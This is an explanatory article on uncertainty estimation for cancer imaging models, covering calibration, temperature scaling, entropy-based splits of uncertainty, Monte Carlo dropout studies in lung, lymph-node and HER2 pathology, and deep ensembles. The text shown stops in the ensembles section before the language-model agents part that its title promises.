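# Uncertainty estimation in cancer imaging and oncology models, and what carries over to language-model agents

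## What a cancer model's confidence means and how uncertainty is measured

Uncertainty estimation, also known as uncertainty quantification, assesses how far to trust a single prediction from a machine-learning model. In cancer care, the predictions mostly come from neural networks, programs that learn a task from labelled examples by adjusting large numbers of internal values called weights. Researchers train them on mammograms, ultrasound, CT and MRI scans, and whole-slide images, which are digitised microscope slides that software cuts into small squares, or tiles, for analysis. An accuracy figure such as 94% describes performance across a whole test set, so a clinician can learn little from it about an individual patient. An uncertainty score applies to one prediction and is higher when the model is more likely to be wrong. A hospital can use the score for referral, which means it withholds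 the model's answer in uncertain cases and sends them to a clinician.

Cancer models have three main tasks. Classification assigns an image or a tile to a class, such as benign or malignant. Segmentation outlines a tumour by assigning a class to every pixel, or to every voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent) of a scan. Outcome prediction estimates a future outcome, such as whether a cancer will return within five years. Researchers check a classification against a pathologist's diagnosis, an outline against an expert's hand-drawn contour, and a predicted outcome against months or years of follow-up. Most measures of uncertainty began in classification, where they are easiest to explain.

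### From image to probability

The last layer of a classification network produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit for class k, and the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose a network gives a thyroid nodule a logit of 3 for malignant and 0 for benign. The exponentials are about 20.1 and 1, so the probability of malignancy is 20.1/21.1, or 0.95. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. In segmentation, the network repeats the calculation for each pixel or voxel, as Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2022) describe in their review of medical imaging, *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions*.

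The formula guarantees only that the outputs are positive and add up to one. Neither it nor training guarantees that 95 of every 100 nodules with a score of 0.95 are malignant. Networks usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct class. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) traced how this inflates confidence. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the cross-entropy further only by pushing those probabilities closer to one. In an experiment on everyday photographs, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% during a stretch of training in which the cross-entropy on those images rose, so the network became more accurate while its probabilities became less reliable.

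Softmax also divides all the probability among the classes the network knows. *UQMIA*, a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging (Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues, 2026), points out that a standard classifier produces scores that sum to one for every input, however little the input resembles the training data. A lung-cancer model shown a kidney tumour will still divide the probability among its lung diagnoses, and may give most of it to one of them.

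A subtler and more common problem is domain shift, a systematic difference between the training data and the data in use, which may come from another scanner, another laboratory's staining or a different patient population. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, describe a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. The researchers trained models to classify how aggressive a cancer was, using scans from one manufacturer or protocol, and tested them on scans from another. The models' AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random case of aggressive cancer above a random case without it, fell by 0.05 on average. A clinician might not notice this from the softmax output, because the logits depend on how the network has learned to measure contrast, texture and shape, and an unfamiliar scanner can raise a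 logit as easily as lower it.

### Calibration, and how to repair it

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency: of the cases given an 80% probability of cancer, about 80% turn out to have it. Guo and colleagues define it for the model's confidence in whichever class it predicts. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p

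No finite test set can check this for every value of p, so researchers sort the test cases into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of cases in bin m and n the total. Take 100 biopsy tiles. In one bin, 60 tiles have an average confidence of 0.95 and the model is right on 54 of them, or 90%. In another, 40 tiles have an average confidence of 0.70 and the model is right on 24, or 60%. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. In this example the model is overconfident, since its confidence exceeds its accuracy in both bins.

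Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, note that this measure depends on how the researcher draws the bins and is unstable on small test sets. They therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. It needs no bins, but it mixes calibration with accuracy, so a better classifier can improve its Brier score without becoming better calibrated. Both measures also depend on the quality of the labels. When experts disagree about a case, a single "correct" label hides their disagreement. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) identifies this ambiguity as a source of calibration error that earlier work had not addressed.

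The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose. It divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

qₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

With T = 2, the thyroid nodule's logits become 1.5 and 0, and its probability of malignancy falls from 0.95 to 0.82. A temperature below 1 would raise it. The developer picks the T that minimises cross-entropy on labelled cases held back from training. The order of the logits does not change, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the expected calibration error of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on photographs in 100 classes.

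That result depends on the held-back cases resembling the cases the model is later used on. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested what happens when they do not, using photographs corrupted by noise, blur and similar damage at five levels of severity. Temperature scaling helped less as the damage grew. At the worst level, one recent network's calibration error was 0.034 higher with scaling than without it. This happened because several newer networks were underconfident on ordinary photographs, so scaling raised their confidence, which made calibration worse once their accuracy had collapsed. The results on cancer images did not fully match those on photographs. On skin-lesion images, corruption raised both the calibration error and the error rate for every type of network tested, and on a small breast-ultrasound set the usual corrections helped less than they had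 on photographs.

Results are similar when the equipment really changes. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, which included grading breast density on mammograms from different scanners and finding tumour in lymph-node tiles with different staining. For single networks, calibration under shift improved most reliably when they added photographs of surface textures, unrelated to medicine, to the cases used for fitting the temperature, with about one photograph for every ten cases. This often made calibration worse on familiar data. A plausible explanation is that the irrelevant photographs lower confidence everywhere, which suits an unfamiliar hospital better than a familiar one.

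Developers cannot safely choose a calibration method by its results on familiar data, either. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven methods on eight models that process medical images and text together, first on familiar data and then on outside data from eye, chest and tissue imaging. The ranking on familiar data only weakly predicted the ranking on outside data.

The loss can be large. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained and calibrated their system on 5,000 ultrasound images, then applied it unchanged to 614 images from another collection. Its AUROC for detecting cancer fell from 0.94 to 0.79, and its expected calibration error rose from 0.014 to 0.19. In the second collection, 38% of nodules were malignant, against 71% in the first, and the two collections marked nodules differently,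 so we cannot tell from these results how much of the fall the ultrasound machines caused.

The share of malignant cases affects what a model's confidence means, even when the images look the same. Sadib and colleagues calculated what their system's recommendation for a needle biopsy would mean at different rates of cancer, holding its behaviour on malignant and benign nodules fixed. If 70% of nodules were malignant, about 95% of those recommended for biopsy would be cancer, compared with 29% if only 5% were malignant. A probability calibrated in a specialist clinic is therefore too high for a screening population, where cancer is far rarer, and the model needs new labelled cases or at least a correction for the local rate.

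### Two sources of uncertainty

A model can give a probability of 0.5 for different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself, such as a blurred or ambiguous image, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, which more or better training data could reduce. According to a tutorial by the medical-imaging group CREATIS-MYRIAD, high aleatoric uncertainty suggests another test, since the image does not contain enough information. It treats high epistemic uncertainty as a sign that the model may be failing on this input, so the clinician should set the prediction aside, and the case is useful to the developer for further training.

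A single softmax output cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Lambert and colleagues class it as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty only, because the network's weights are fixed and the output does not show how the prediction would change under different, equally reasonable weights. The standard remedy is to compare several probabilities for the same patient, taken from repeated runs of one network or from several networks.

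The comparison uses entropy, a measure of how undecided a probability is. For two classes,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 bits when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. If M models give the probabilities p₁ to p_M, with mean p̄, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + disagreement

The left side is total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual models represents the aleatoric part, and the disagreement between them, called mutual information, represents the epistemic part. Developers calculate the disagreement by subtracting the average entropy from the total. The table shows this calculation for three patients and four models.

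| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of cancer | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 |
| Mean probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Total uncertainty (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Average entropy of the models (bits) | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Disagreement (bits) | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

Patients A and B have the same mean probability and the same total uncertainty of 1 bit. For patient A, every model outputs 0.5, so all of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. For patient B, each model outputs either 0.05 or 0.95, which has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the remaining 0.71 bits come from disagreement between the models. Averaging the outputs into one probability would have hidden this difference. If patient C's lesion is benign, the method misses the error, because all four models have made the same mistake and both parts of the uncertainty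 score stay low.

The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" imply a firmer distinction than the calculations support. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention because the same variability can fall under either heading, depending on the type of model and the information it receives. For example, a shadow that no model can interpret from one mammographic view may become clear with a second, so the uncertainty is irreducible only for a model limited to one view.

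Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, found several incoherencies in mutual information itself and questioned whether total uncertainty should split into a sum at all. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists, among other problems, that disagreement does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. If complete ignorance means that the models' outputs spread evenly over every value from 0 to 1, the disagreement is about 0.28 bits, but it is a full bit when half the models output exactly 0 and half exactly 1. The same paper cites evidence that estimates of epistemic uncertainty drop to nearly random performance once the data contain a fair amount of aleatoric uncertainty, as medical images usually do. Disagreement is still a useful signal, but a high or low value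 does not by itself show the cause, and its usefulness has to be tested for each model.

### Three tests of an uncertainty score

Calibration is one such test. It checks whether the stated probabilities match observed rates on average, and it matters most when clinicians read them as risks or guidelines set thresholds on them.

Another test checks only the order of the uncertainty scores. The AUROC for detecting errors is the probability that a random wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a random correct one. A value of 0.5 means the score does no better than chance at picking out mistakes, and 1.0 means every mistake ranks above every correct answer. This measure is easily confused with the AUROC for detecting cancer, which measures how well the predicted probability alone ranks malignant cases above benign ones. A model can separate cancers from benign lesions very well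 even if its uncertainty scores don't help identify its few mistakes.

The test closest to clinical use plots the error rate against the answered share, the share of cases the model decides itself. The researcher sorts the test cases from least to most uncertain, lets the model answer the least uncertain fraction s, and counts the mistakes:

error rate at s = wrong answers among the s × n least uncertain cases / (s × n)

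At s = 1 the model answers every case, and the curve shows its ordinary error rate. If the score is useful, the curve falls as the model refers more cases. The area under the curve summarizes the whole range in one number, and lower is better. Sadib and colleagues also calculate a variant that divides the mistakes by all n cases, which gives the share of all tested patients who would receive a wrong automatic answer.

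Three hypothetical models, each run on 100 cases, show how much the tests' results can differ. The steady model has a confidence of 0.80 on every case and is right on 80. The sharp model is also right on 80, but its confidence is 0.99 when it is right and 0.97 when it is wrong. The weak model has the same confidence as the sharp model when right and when wrong, but it is right on only 60.

| Model | Expected calibration error | AUROC for detecting errors | Error rate at an answered share of 80% |
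|---|---|---|---|
| Steady (80 right) | 0 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Sharp (80 right) | 0.19 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Weak (60 right) | 0.38 | 1.0 | 25% |

The steady model is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for referral because it is the same for every case. The sharp model's probabilities are badly inflated, yet referring its 20 least confident cases removes every mistake. The weak model ranks its errors just as well, but it makes so many that 20 remain among the 80 answers left after 20 referrals, which is worse than the steady model's result. A high AUROC for detecting errors therefore doesn't show that the remaining answers are safe, and a developer who compares two models on that number alone can pick the more dangerous one.

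A classifier can rank pathology images well but give them bad probabilities. Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, trained two classifiers to find breast-cancer metastases in about 300,000 lymph-node tiles from three hospitals and tested them on tiles from another hospital. Both classifiers used the same image features and the same type of statistical model, which bases a tile's probability on its similarity to training tiles. They differed mainly in how they approximated the calculation. Their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.994 and 0.992. The classifier with the slightly higher AUROC had an expected calibration error of 0.173, compared with 0.021 for the other. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it missed 30% of the tumour tiles, while the other missed 3%.

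These figures are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If many tumour tiles score 0.4 and nearly all healthy tiles score less, the ranking is close to perfect, but those tumour tiles are still classified as healthy at a threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold would recover most of them, but choosing it requires labelled slides from the new hospital. The test also assessed single tiles, whereas a patient's slide contains thousands, and missing some tumour tiles does not always mean missing the tumour.

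In the thyroid study, the choice of score mattered even when the predictions stayed the same. Sadib and colleagues ranked the same answers by disagreement between models, by the variance of the models' probabilities, and by a score based on the highest softmax probability. Both simpler scores ranked the errors better than disagreement did, as measured by the area under the error curve. Patient A in the earlier table suggests a reason. When every model outputs 0.5, the answer will often be wrong, yet disagreement is zero, so a rule based on disagreement alone would accept the model's answer. To catch such cases, Sadib and colleagues added a second rule that sent every nodule with a middling probability to a radiologist, regardless of disagreement.

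Such results are hard to compare across the literature because studies report different measures. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* (2022) systematically reviewed 22 studies. Some reported calibration error, others plotted accuracy against the share of cases retained, and others gave only the average uncertainty score. Two of the studies, one on breast cancer and one on COVID-19, had the same lead author and used the same technique, but the reviewers could not compare them because they reported different measures.

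## Monte Carlo dropout: one network run many times

Measuring disagreement requires several probabilities for the same patient. Monte Carlo dropout gets them from a single trained network by running it repeatedly and switching off a different random part each time. It approximates a Bayesian calculation that is too large to carry out in full.

### An average too large to compute

Training ends with one set of weights, but many other sets would fit the training images about as well. These alternatives may agree on a typical tumour and differ on a rare one. The Bayesian approach is to let every possible set of weights make a prediction, then average the predictions, with more influence for weights that fit the training data better:

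p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the new image, y the diagnosis, D the training data and w one complete set of weights. The term p(y | x, w) is the ordinary softmax output of a network with those weights. The term p(w | D), called the posterior, is the plausibility of those weights given the training data. It comes from Bayes' rule:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

A developer can calculate the numerator of this fraction for any one set of weights by multiplying the probability the network gives to the training labels by p(w), the plausibility of the weights before any data. The denominator is impractical to calculate because it sums the numerator over every possible set of weights. For a network with only 1,000 weights, each with ten possible values, the sum would have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ terms, and networks that read medical images have millions of weights.

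### Dropout as an approximation

Developers first used dropout only during training. At each step the software sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them and is less likely to memorise its training images. Normally they switch dropout off before using the network. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. Each run, or pass, then uses a different random subset of units, which amounts to a slightly different network. With T passes, the impossible integral becomes a short sum:

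p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/T) Σₜ p(y | x, wₜ)

The average of the passes is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty score. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation:

s = √[ (1/T) Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)² ]

where pₜ is the probability of cancer in pass t and p̄ is the average. The entropy measures from the previous section work on the same passes.

Suppose five passes on one tile give cancer probabilities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.95, 0.88 and 0.92. The average is 0.90 and the spread about 0.03. Five passes on another tile give 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.8, with an average of 0.60 and a spread of about 0.26. At a threshold of 0.5 the model classifies both tiles as cancer, but two of the five passes on the second tile gave probabilities below the threshold.

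A small example shows how dropout can expose a fragile prediction. Imagine that the last layer adds up contributions from four units to get the logit for cancer, while the logit for benign stays at 0. For one patient, each unit contributes 0.5. For another, one unit contributes 5 and the other three contribute −1 each. Both logits are 2, so both patients get a probability of 0.88. Removing any one unit lowers the first patient's probability only to 0.82. Removing the second patient's strongest unit lowers the probability to 0.05, and removing one of the others raises it to 0.95. (Real software also rescales the remaining units, which I have left out here for simplicity.)

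Gal and Ghahramani justified this procedure mathematically. They treated the thinned networks as samples from a probability distribution, and showed that ordinary dropout training in effect brings this distribution as close as it can to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions, and it usually becomes less certain away from its training data. The result does not guarantee a close match, because the approximation can only contain networks made by deleting units from one set of learned weights.

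The derivation also assumes dropout before every layer of weights. According to the survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), developers commonly apply it only near the end of the network. The weights in the earlier layers, which extract colour, texture and shape from the image, then stay the same in every pass. If those layers extract misleading features from an unfamiliar stain, every pass uses the same features.

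### From tiles to slides in lung cancer

In *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology* (2022), Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues trained networks to distinguish lung adenocarcinoma from lung squamous cell carcinoma. The distinction guides treatment, and pathologists sometimes need extra antibody stains to make it. The training data were 941 slides, one per patient, from the public Cancer Genome Atlas. The researchers added two layers with a 10% dropout rate to the end of an existing image network and ran each tile through the resulting network 30 times.

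A typical training slide contained about 1,000 tiles, so getting one answer per slide required a rule for combining tile scores. The rule discarded every tile whose spread reached a set threshold. It then averaged the remaining tiles' predictions to get the slide's prediction, and averaged their spreads to get its uncertainty score. The prediction counted as confident if this score was below a second threshold. The table shows the calculation for an invented slide with four tiles and a tile threshold of 0.05. A prediction near 1 means squamous cell carcinoma and one near 0 means adenocarcinoma.

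| Tile | Average of 30 passes | Spread | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.03 | Yes |
| B | 0.60 | 0.26 | No |
| C | 0.80 | 0.02 | Yes |
| D | 0.30 | 0.12 | No |

The slide's prediction is 0.85, the average of tiles A and C, and its uncertainty score is 0.025. Without the filter, the prediction would have been 0.65. Discarding tiles makes sense because much of a slide shows no tumour. When two pathologists reviewed a group of low-confidence tiles far from either cancer type, they found mostly normal lung and supporting tissue.

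The rule has two weaknesses that follow from its formulas. The slide's score does not depend on how many tiles the filter removed, so a slide with three confident tiles out of 1,000 can count as confident. The score also does not measure disagreement between confident tiles. If half of them indicate one cancer and half the other, the spread within each tile may still be tiny.

### Thresholds set on training data

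Dolezal and colleagues chose both thresholds by treating the uncertainty score as a test for wrong predictions. For each possible threshold they calculated Youden's index:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity here is the share of wrong predictions with uncertainty at or above the threshold, and specificity is the share of correct predictions below it. The best threshold has the highest J. Finding it requires knowing which predictions were wrong. In several earlier pathology studies, researchers had picked thresholds by hand after seeing the uncertainty scores of their test cases.

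This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test set influences the model's design and makes the result look better than it is. Suppose a test set contains three errors, with spreads of 0.08, 0.09 and 0.12, and a researcher who has seen them sets the threshold just below 0.08. The researcher can then report that every confident answer was correct. But at the next hospital an error may have a spread of 0.06, and nobody will know in advance to lower the threshold.

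To avoid this, Dolezal and colleagues used nested cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation divides the data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats until each part has served as the test. The researchers used three parts, and within each training set they ran a second cross-validation with five parts, which produced five candidates for each threshold. They kept the lowest tile threshold and the highest slide threshold, and only then applied them to the part left out of that training set. This requires more slides, because the same training data must supply both the weights and the thresholds.

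The resulting numbers apply only to the model that produced them. An example in histox's *Uncertainty Quantification*, a guide to software for this method, uses a tile threshold of 0.027. A model with that threshold would discard even the steadier tile in the five-pass example above, whose spread was 0.03.

### Results at other hospitals and on other cancers

The researchers then fixed the thresholds and tested the method on slides from other sources, including 416 patients in a multi-institution collection and 186 patients at the Mayo Clinic. They also tested the lung model on tumours of the same two types from other organs. In each case, they compared the method with a standard network without dropout-based uncertainty.

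| Test set | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on confident cases | Answered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, several institutions (416 patients) | 85.3% | 97.5% | 66–100%* |
| Lung, Mayo Clinic (186 patients) | 94.1% | 100% | 71–95%* |
| Squamous cancers of other organs (700 slides) | 98.6% | 99.8% | 66% |
| Adenocarcinomas of other organs (2,456 slides) | 76.3% | 95.2% | 59% |

*Range across models trained on different numbers of slides; the accuracies are for models trained on all 941.

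Dolezal and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of lung predictions are low-confidence. If that share held among the 416 patients, pathologists would have to diagnose the 104 with low-confidence predictions. About 8 of the rest would receive a wrong automatic diagnosis, compared with about 61 if the standard network were used for all 416. The perfect score at the Mayo Clinic is based on at most 176 patients, too few to rule out a true error rate of around 2%.

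The method did much worse on out-of-scope inputs. The researchers gave the lung model 4,015 slides of tumours from other organs that were neither adenocarcinoma nor squamous cell carcinoma, so neither answer could be right. The model referred 78.5% of them. It gave the other 862 slides (21.5%) a confident diagnosis, 412 as squamous cell carcinoma and 450 as adenocarcinoma. A later single-pass method outperformed dropout on the same lung task.

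Ambiguous images, by contrast, rarely received a confident answer. Dolezal and colleagues used an image generator to make artificial slides halfway between the two lung cancers, gave them random labels, and mixed them into the data. At most 0.8% of these slides received a confident answer, compared with 71% to 93% of the real ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the network was trained on slides like these and could learn that their labels were unpredictable. Even so, the result suggests that the spread responds better to ambiguity between known diagnoses than to a tumour of an unknown kind, although researchers usually present it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

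The benefit also depended on the balance between the two cancers. When one was three times as common as the other, confident predictions still beat the standard network's, provided there were at least 200 slides. At a ratio of ten to one, the advantage disappeared. The largest of these experiments had only 26 slides of the rarer cancer for both training and setting thresholds, so the cause could be the imbalance or the shortage of examples. Either would matter in cancer screening, where nearly all the images are normal.

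### Lymph nodes and surgical pathology

Dropout has also done well on scans. *Current Applications of Artificial Intelligence to Classify Cervical Lymph Nodes* (Santer, Kloppenburg and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 13 studies of AI for finding cancer in the neck's lymph nodes. The study with the most nodes, published in 2020, used dropout to flag unreliable predictions on 791 nodes from 129 patients with throat cancer. The patients had PET and CT scans before surgeons removed the nodes. Pathologists then examined the tissue, which is a stronger check than a radiologist's reading of the same scan.

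The network classified 187 nodes from patients it had not trained on. It missed 2 malignant nodes and flagged 16 benign ones as malignant. The researchers ran it 300 times per node and used the entropy of the average probability as the uncertainty score. They set the cut-off at the median score of the network's mistakes on a separate validation set. Below the cut-off, the network found every malignant node and correctly cleared 98% of the benign ones. Above it, the network found 67% of the malignant nodes and cleared 41% of the benign ones.

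These percentages imply that about 28 of the 187 nodes were above the cut-off. These 28 included the two missed cancers and 13 of the 16 false alarms, so referring 15% of the nodes would have removed most of the errors. However, the test was fairly easy, because the researchers left out any node they could not confidently match to the pathology report, and the typical malignant node in the test set was about 60 times the volume of the typical benign one.

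The study also labelled its dropout score "epistemic", but the entropy of an average probability measures total uncertainty. A second score, meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, came from copies of each scan altered with small shifts, rotations and blurring. It gave almost the same results. Both scores were probably high for the same borderline nodes.

The same group got weaker results on a harder task. In *Uncertainty estimations methods for a deep learning model*, Dohopolski, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to predict which of 271 patients would need a feeding tube or lose at least 10% of their weight during radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. The network's AUROC was 0.72. They looked for an uncertainty cut-off that would raise the AUROC by 10% on validation data. Dropout alone did not achieve this, and the methods that did achieved it only by making predictions for just 30% to 40%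 of patients. Santer and colleagues found that all 13 lymph-node studies were retrospective and only one used more than one centre, and they called for randomised trials.

### Scoring HER2 in breast cancer

*Automated HER2 scoring with uncertainty quantification using lensfree holography and deep learning* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used dropout in scoring HER2, a protein that some breast cancers overproduce and certain drugs target. Pathologists stain the tissue and score it 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+. The UCLA team built a low-cost device that records light patterns from the stained tissue without a microscope lens. They tested it on 412 samples from patients outside the training set, comparing its scores with ones verified by at least three pathologists.

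Five separately trained networks chose the HER2 score, and Monte Carlo dropout then decided whether to accept it. With a dropout rate of 70%, the researchers ran each sample 256 times and calculated

F = confidence with dropout off / standard deviation of confidence across the passes

A high F means the answer is confident and stable, and a low F means it is more uncertain. With a confidence of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.05, F is 18. The researchers used validation data to set a threshold for each HER2 score. An F of 18 was enough for a 0, 1+ or 2+, but a 3+ needed 21.2. Because F includes the ordinary confidence, the results do not show how much the dropout passes contributed.

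The system scored 80.8% of the samples correctly before any rejections and 84.9% of the remaining samples correctly afterward. Shen and colleagues report that the thresholds removed 30.4% of the wrong answers and 7.2% of the correct ones, or about 24 of 79 wrong answers and 24 of 333 correct ones. That left answers for 364 samples (88%), of which 55 were still wrong. LabMedica's *Uncertainty-Aware AI Platform Supports Automated HER2 Assessment in Breast Cancer* (2026) gave 84.9% as the accuracy on all 412 samples, which overstates the system's performance.

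The rejections included every 3+ sample that the networks had scored as 0, an error that could deprive a patient of effective treatment. A looser set of thresholds rejected only 3.6% of the correct answers but caught only 20.2% of the wrong ones. One laboratory stained all the tissue, and the researchers discarded poorly stained samples beforehand, so the study does not show how the thresholds would perform elsewhere.

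### Does the spread shrink as data grow?

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as a model learns from more cases, but the spread of dropout predictions may not fall if the dropout rate is fixed. For example, a model might have a single weight, with a learned value of 1, and a dropout rate of 10%. On average, nine passes in ten output 1 and the other outputs 0, so the standard deviation is 0.3 whether the model learned from ten cases or ten million. In *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task*, Yang and Yee (2023) credit Ian Osband with an early form of this criticism. Osband argued in 2016 that dropout estimates risk, the variability that remains however much one knows, rather than uncertainty.

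One of the technique's inventors accepted much of the point. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, acknowledged that at a fixed rate a network can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, and that it cannot shrink them to zero and still explain the data. Their answer was to let the network learn the rate along with the weights, by minimising

loss = −(average log-probability of the training answers) + (1/N) × KL

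where N is the number of training cases and KL measures how far the dropout distribution is from the prior p(w). Part of the KL term pushes the rate towards 50%. As N grows, this term counts for less and the rate can fall. Since a unit is either on or off, the researchers replaced the switch with a smooth version that standard training methods can adjust.

They tested this on artificial data with a known amount of noise. As the training set grew from 10 points to 10,000, the learned dropout rates fell from nearly 50% to between 20% and 40%, epistemic uncertainty shrank, and the noise estimate approached its true value. The cancer studies, by contrast, used rates as different as 5%, 10% and 70%. Dolezal and colleagues took most of their settings from earlier work without tuning them, to avoid fitting them too closely to their slides.

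For referral, a spread that is too large or too small overall does little harm, because the developer sets the threshold for each model and only the order of the cases matters. A spread that fails to rise on unfamiliar cases is more serious. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, 2025) tested for this by fitting a simple curve to data with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network, which samples whole sets of weights, both became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the dropout network's spread stayed almost constant. In a two-dimensional version with 10,000 training points, the dropout network made large errors inside the gap, and its spread did not indicate them.

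Gal and Ghahramani found the opposite in one of their original tests, where the spread grew as they extended a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide into later years. Their networks had 1,024 units per layer, against 32 in Djupskås and colleagues' curve-fitting test. Their results also varied with the network's design, and for one network they had to plot eight standard deviations instead of two to make the uncertainty visible. Djupskås and colleagues say that their toy problems are not enough to reject the method, and neither experiment involved medical images. Dropout may therefore give a useful warning in one cancer model and none in another, so developers need to test it on unfamiliar cases before relying on it. In the curve-fitting test, the uncertainty did widen in the gap when Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks trained from different random starting points, but this required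 training several networks instead of one.

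## Ensembles: disagreement between separately trained models

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. Their average output is the prediction, and their disagreement is the uncertainty score. The networks differ because training is partly random, and each one is complete, unlike the variants that dropout creates by removing parts of a single network.

### Training and averaging

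*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the method as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks. The developer makes M copies of one network design, five by default, each with its own random starting weights. Every copy trains on all the data, in its own random order, with an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy. The copies train independently, so they can run in parallel on different machines. For a new image, the software averages their probabilities, p₁ to p_M, to get p̄.

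Many older ensembles of decision trees trained each tree on a random sample of the cases, drawn with replacement. Such a sample leaves out about 37% of the cases, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that their networks did worse when trained this way. Random starting weights and a random order of training cases made the networks differ enough.

The disagreement can be the entropy gap defined earlier (total entropy minus the networks' average entropy) or the variance of the probabilities. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, show that variance gives a similar split. For two classes it is

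2p̄(1 − p̄) = average of 2pₘ(1 − pₘ) + 2 × variance of pₘ

Suppose five networks give a lymph-node tile cancer probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30. The average is 0.70 and the variance is 0.059. If uncertainty is measured as 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of cancer, the total uncertainty at the average probability is 0.42. The individual networks' uncertainties average 0.30, and the remaining 0.12 comes from disagreement between them.

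When the output is a quantity, such as the brightness of a pixel, each network in the original method predicts a value and a variance. The ensemble's variance is the average predicted variance plus the variance of the predicted values. In a small curve-fitting test, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues got worse uncertainty estimates when they used only the variance of the predicted values.

### Why random starts lead to different networks

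Training adjusts a network's weights step by step to lower the loss. The loss has many separate low regions, and the starting weights help determine which one the network reaches. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, examined this by training the same designs on everyday photographs from different starting weights. The resulting weights had almost nothing in common. Networks with different weights can still give identical predictions, because reordering a network's units changes its weights but not its output, so the researchers also compared the predicted labels.

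Networks trained separately from different starting points often disagreed about the label, even though their accuracy was similar. Snapshots from a single training run agreed much more, and dropout versions of a trained network stayed close to the original. The advantage of separate starts over dropout was larger on harder tasks. The disagreement between networks from different starts may also explain why combining their dropout versions helped in Djupskås and colleagues' curve-fitting test.

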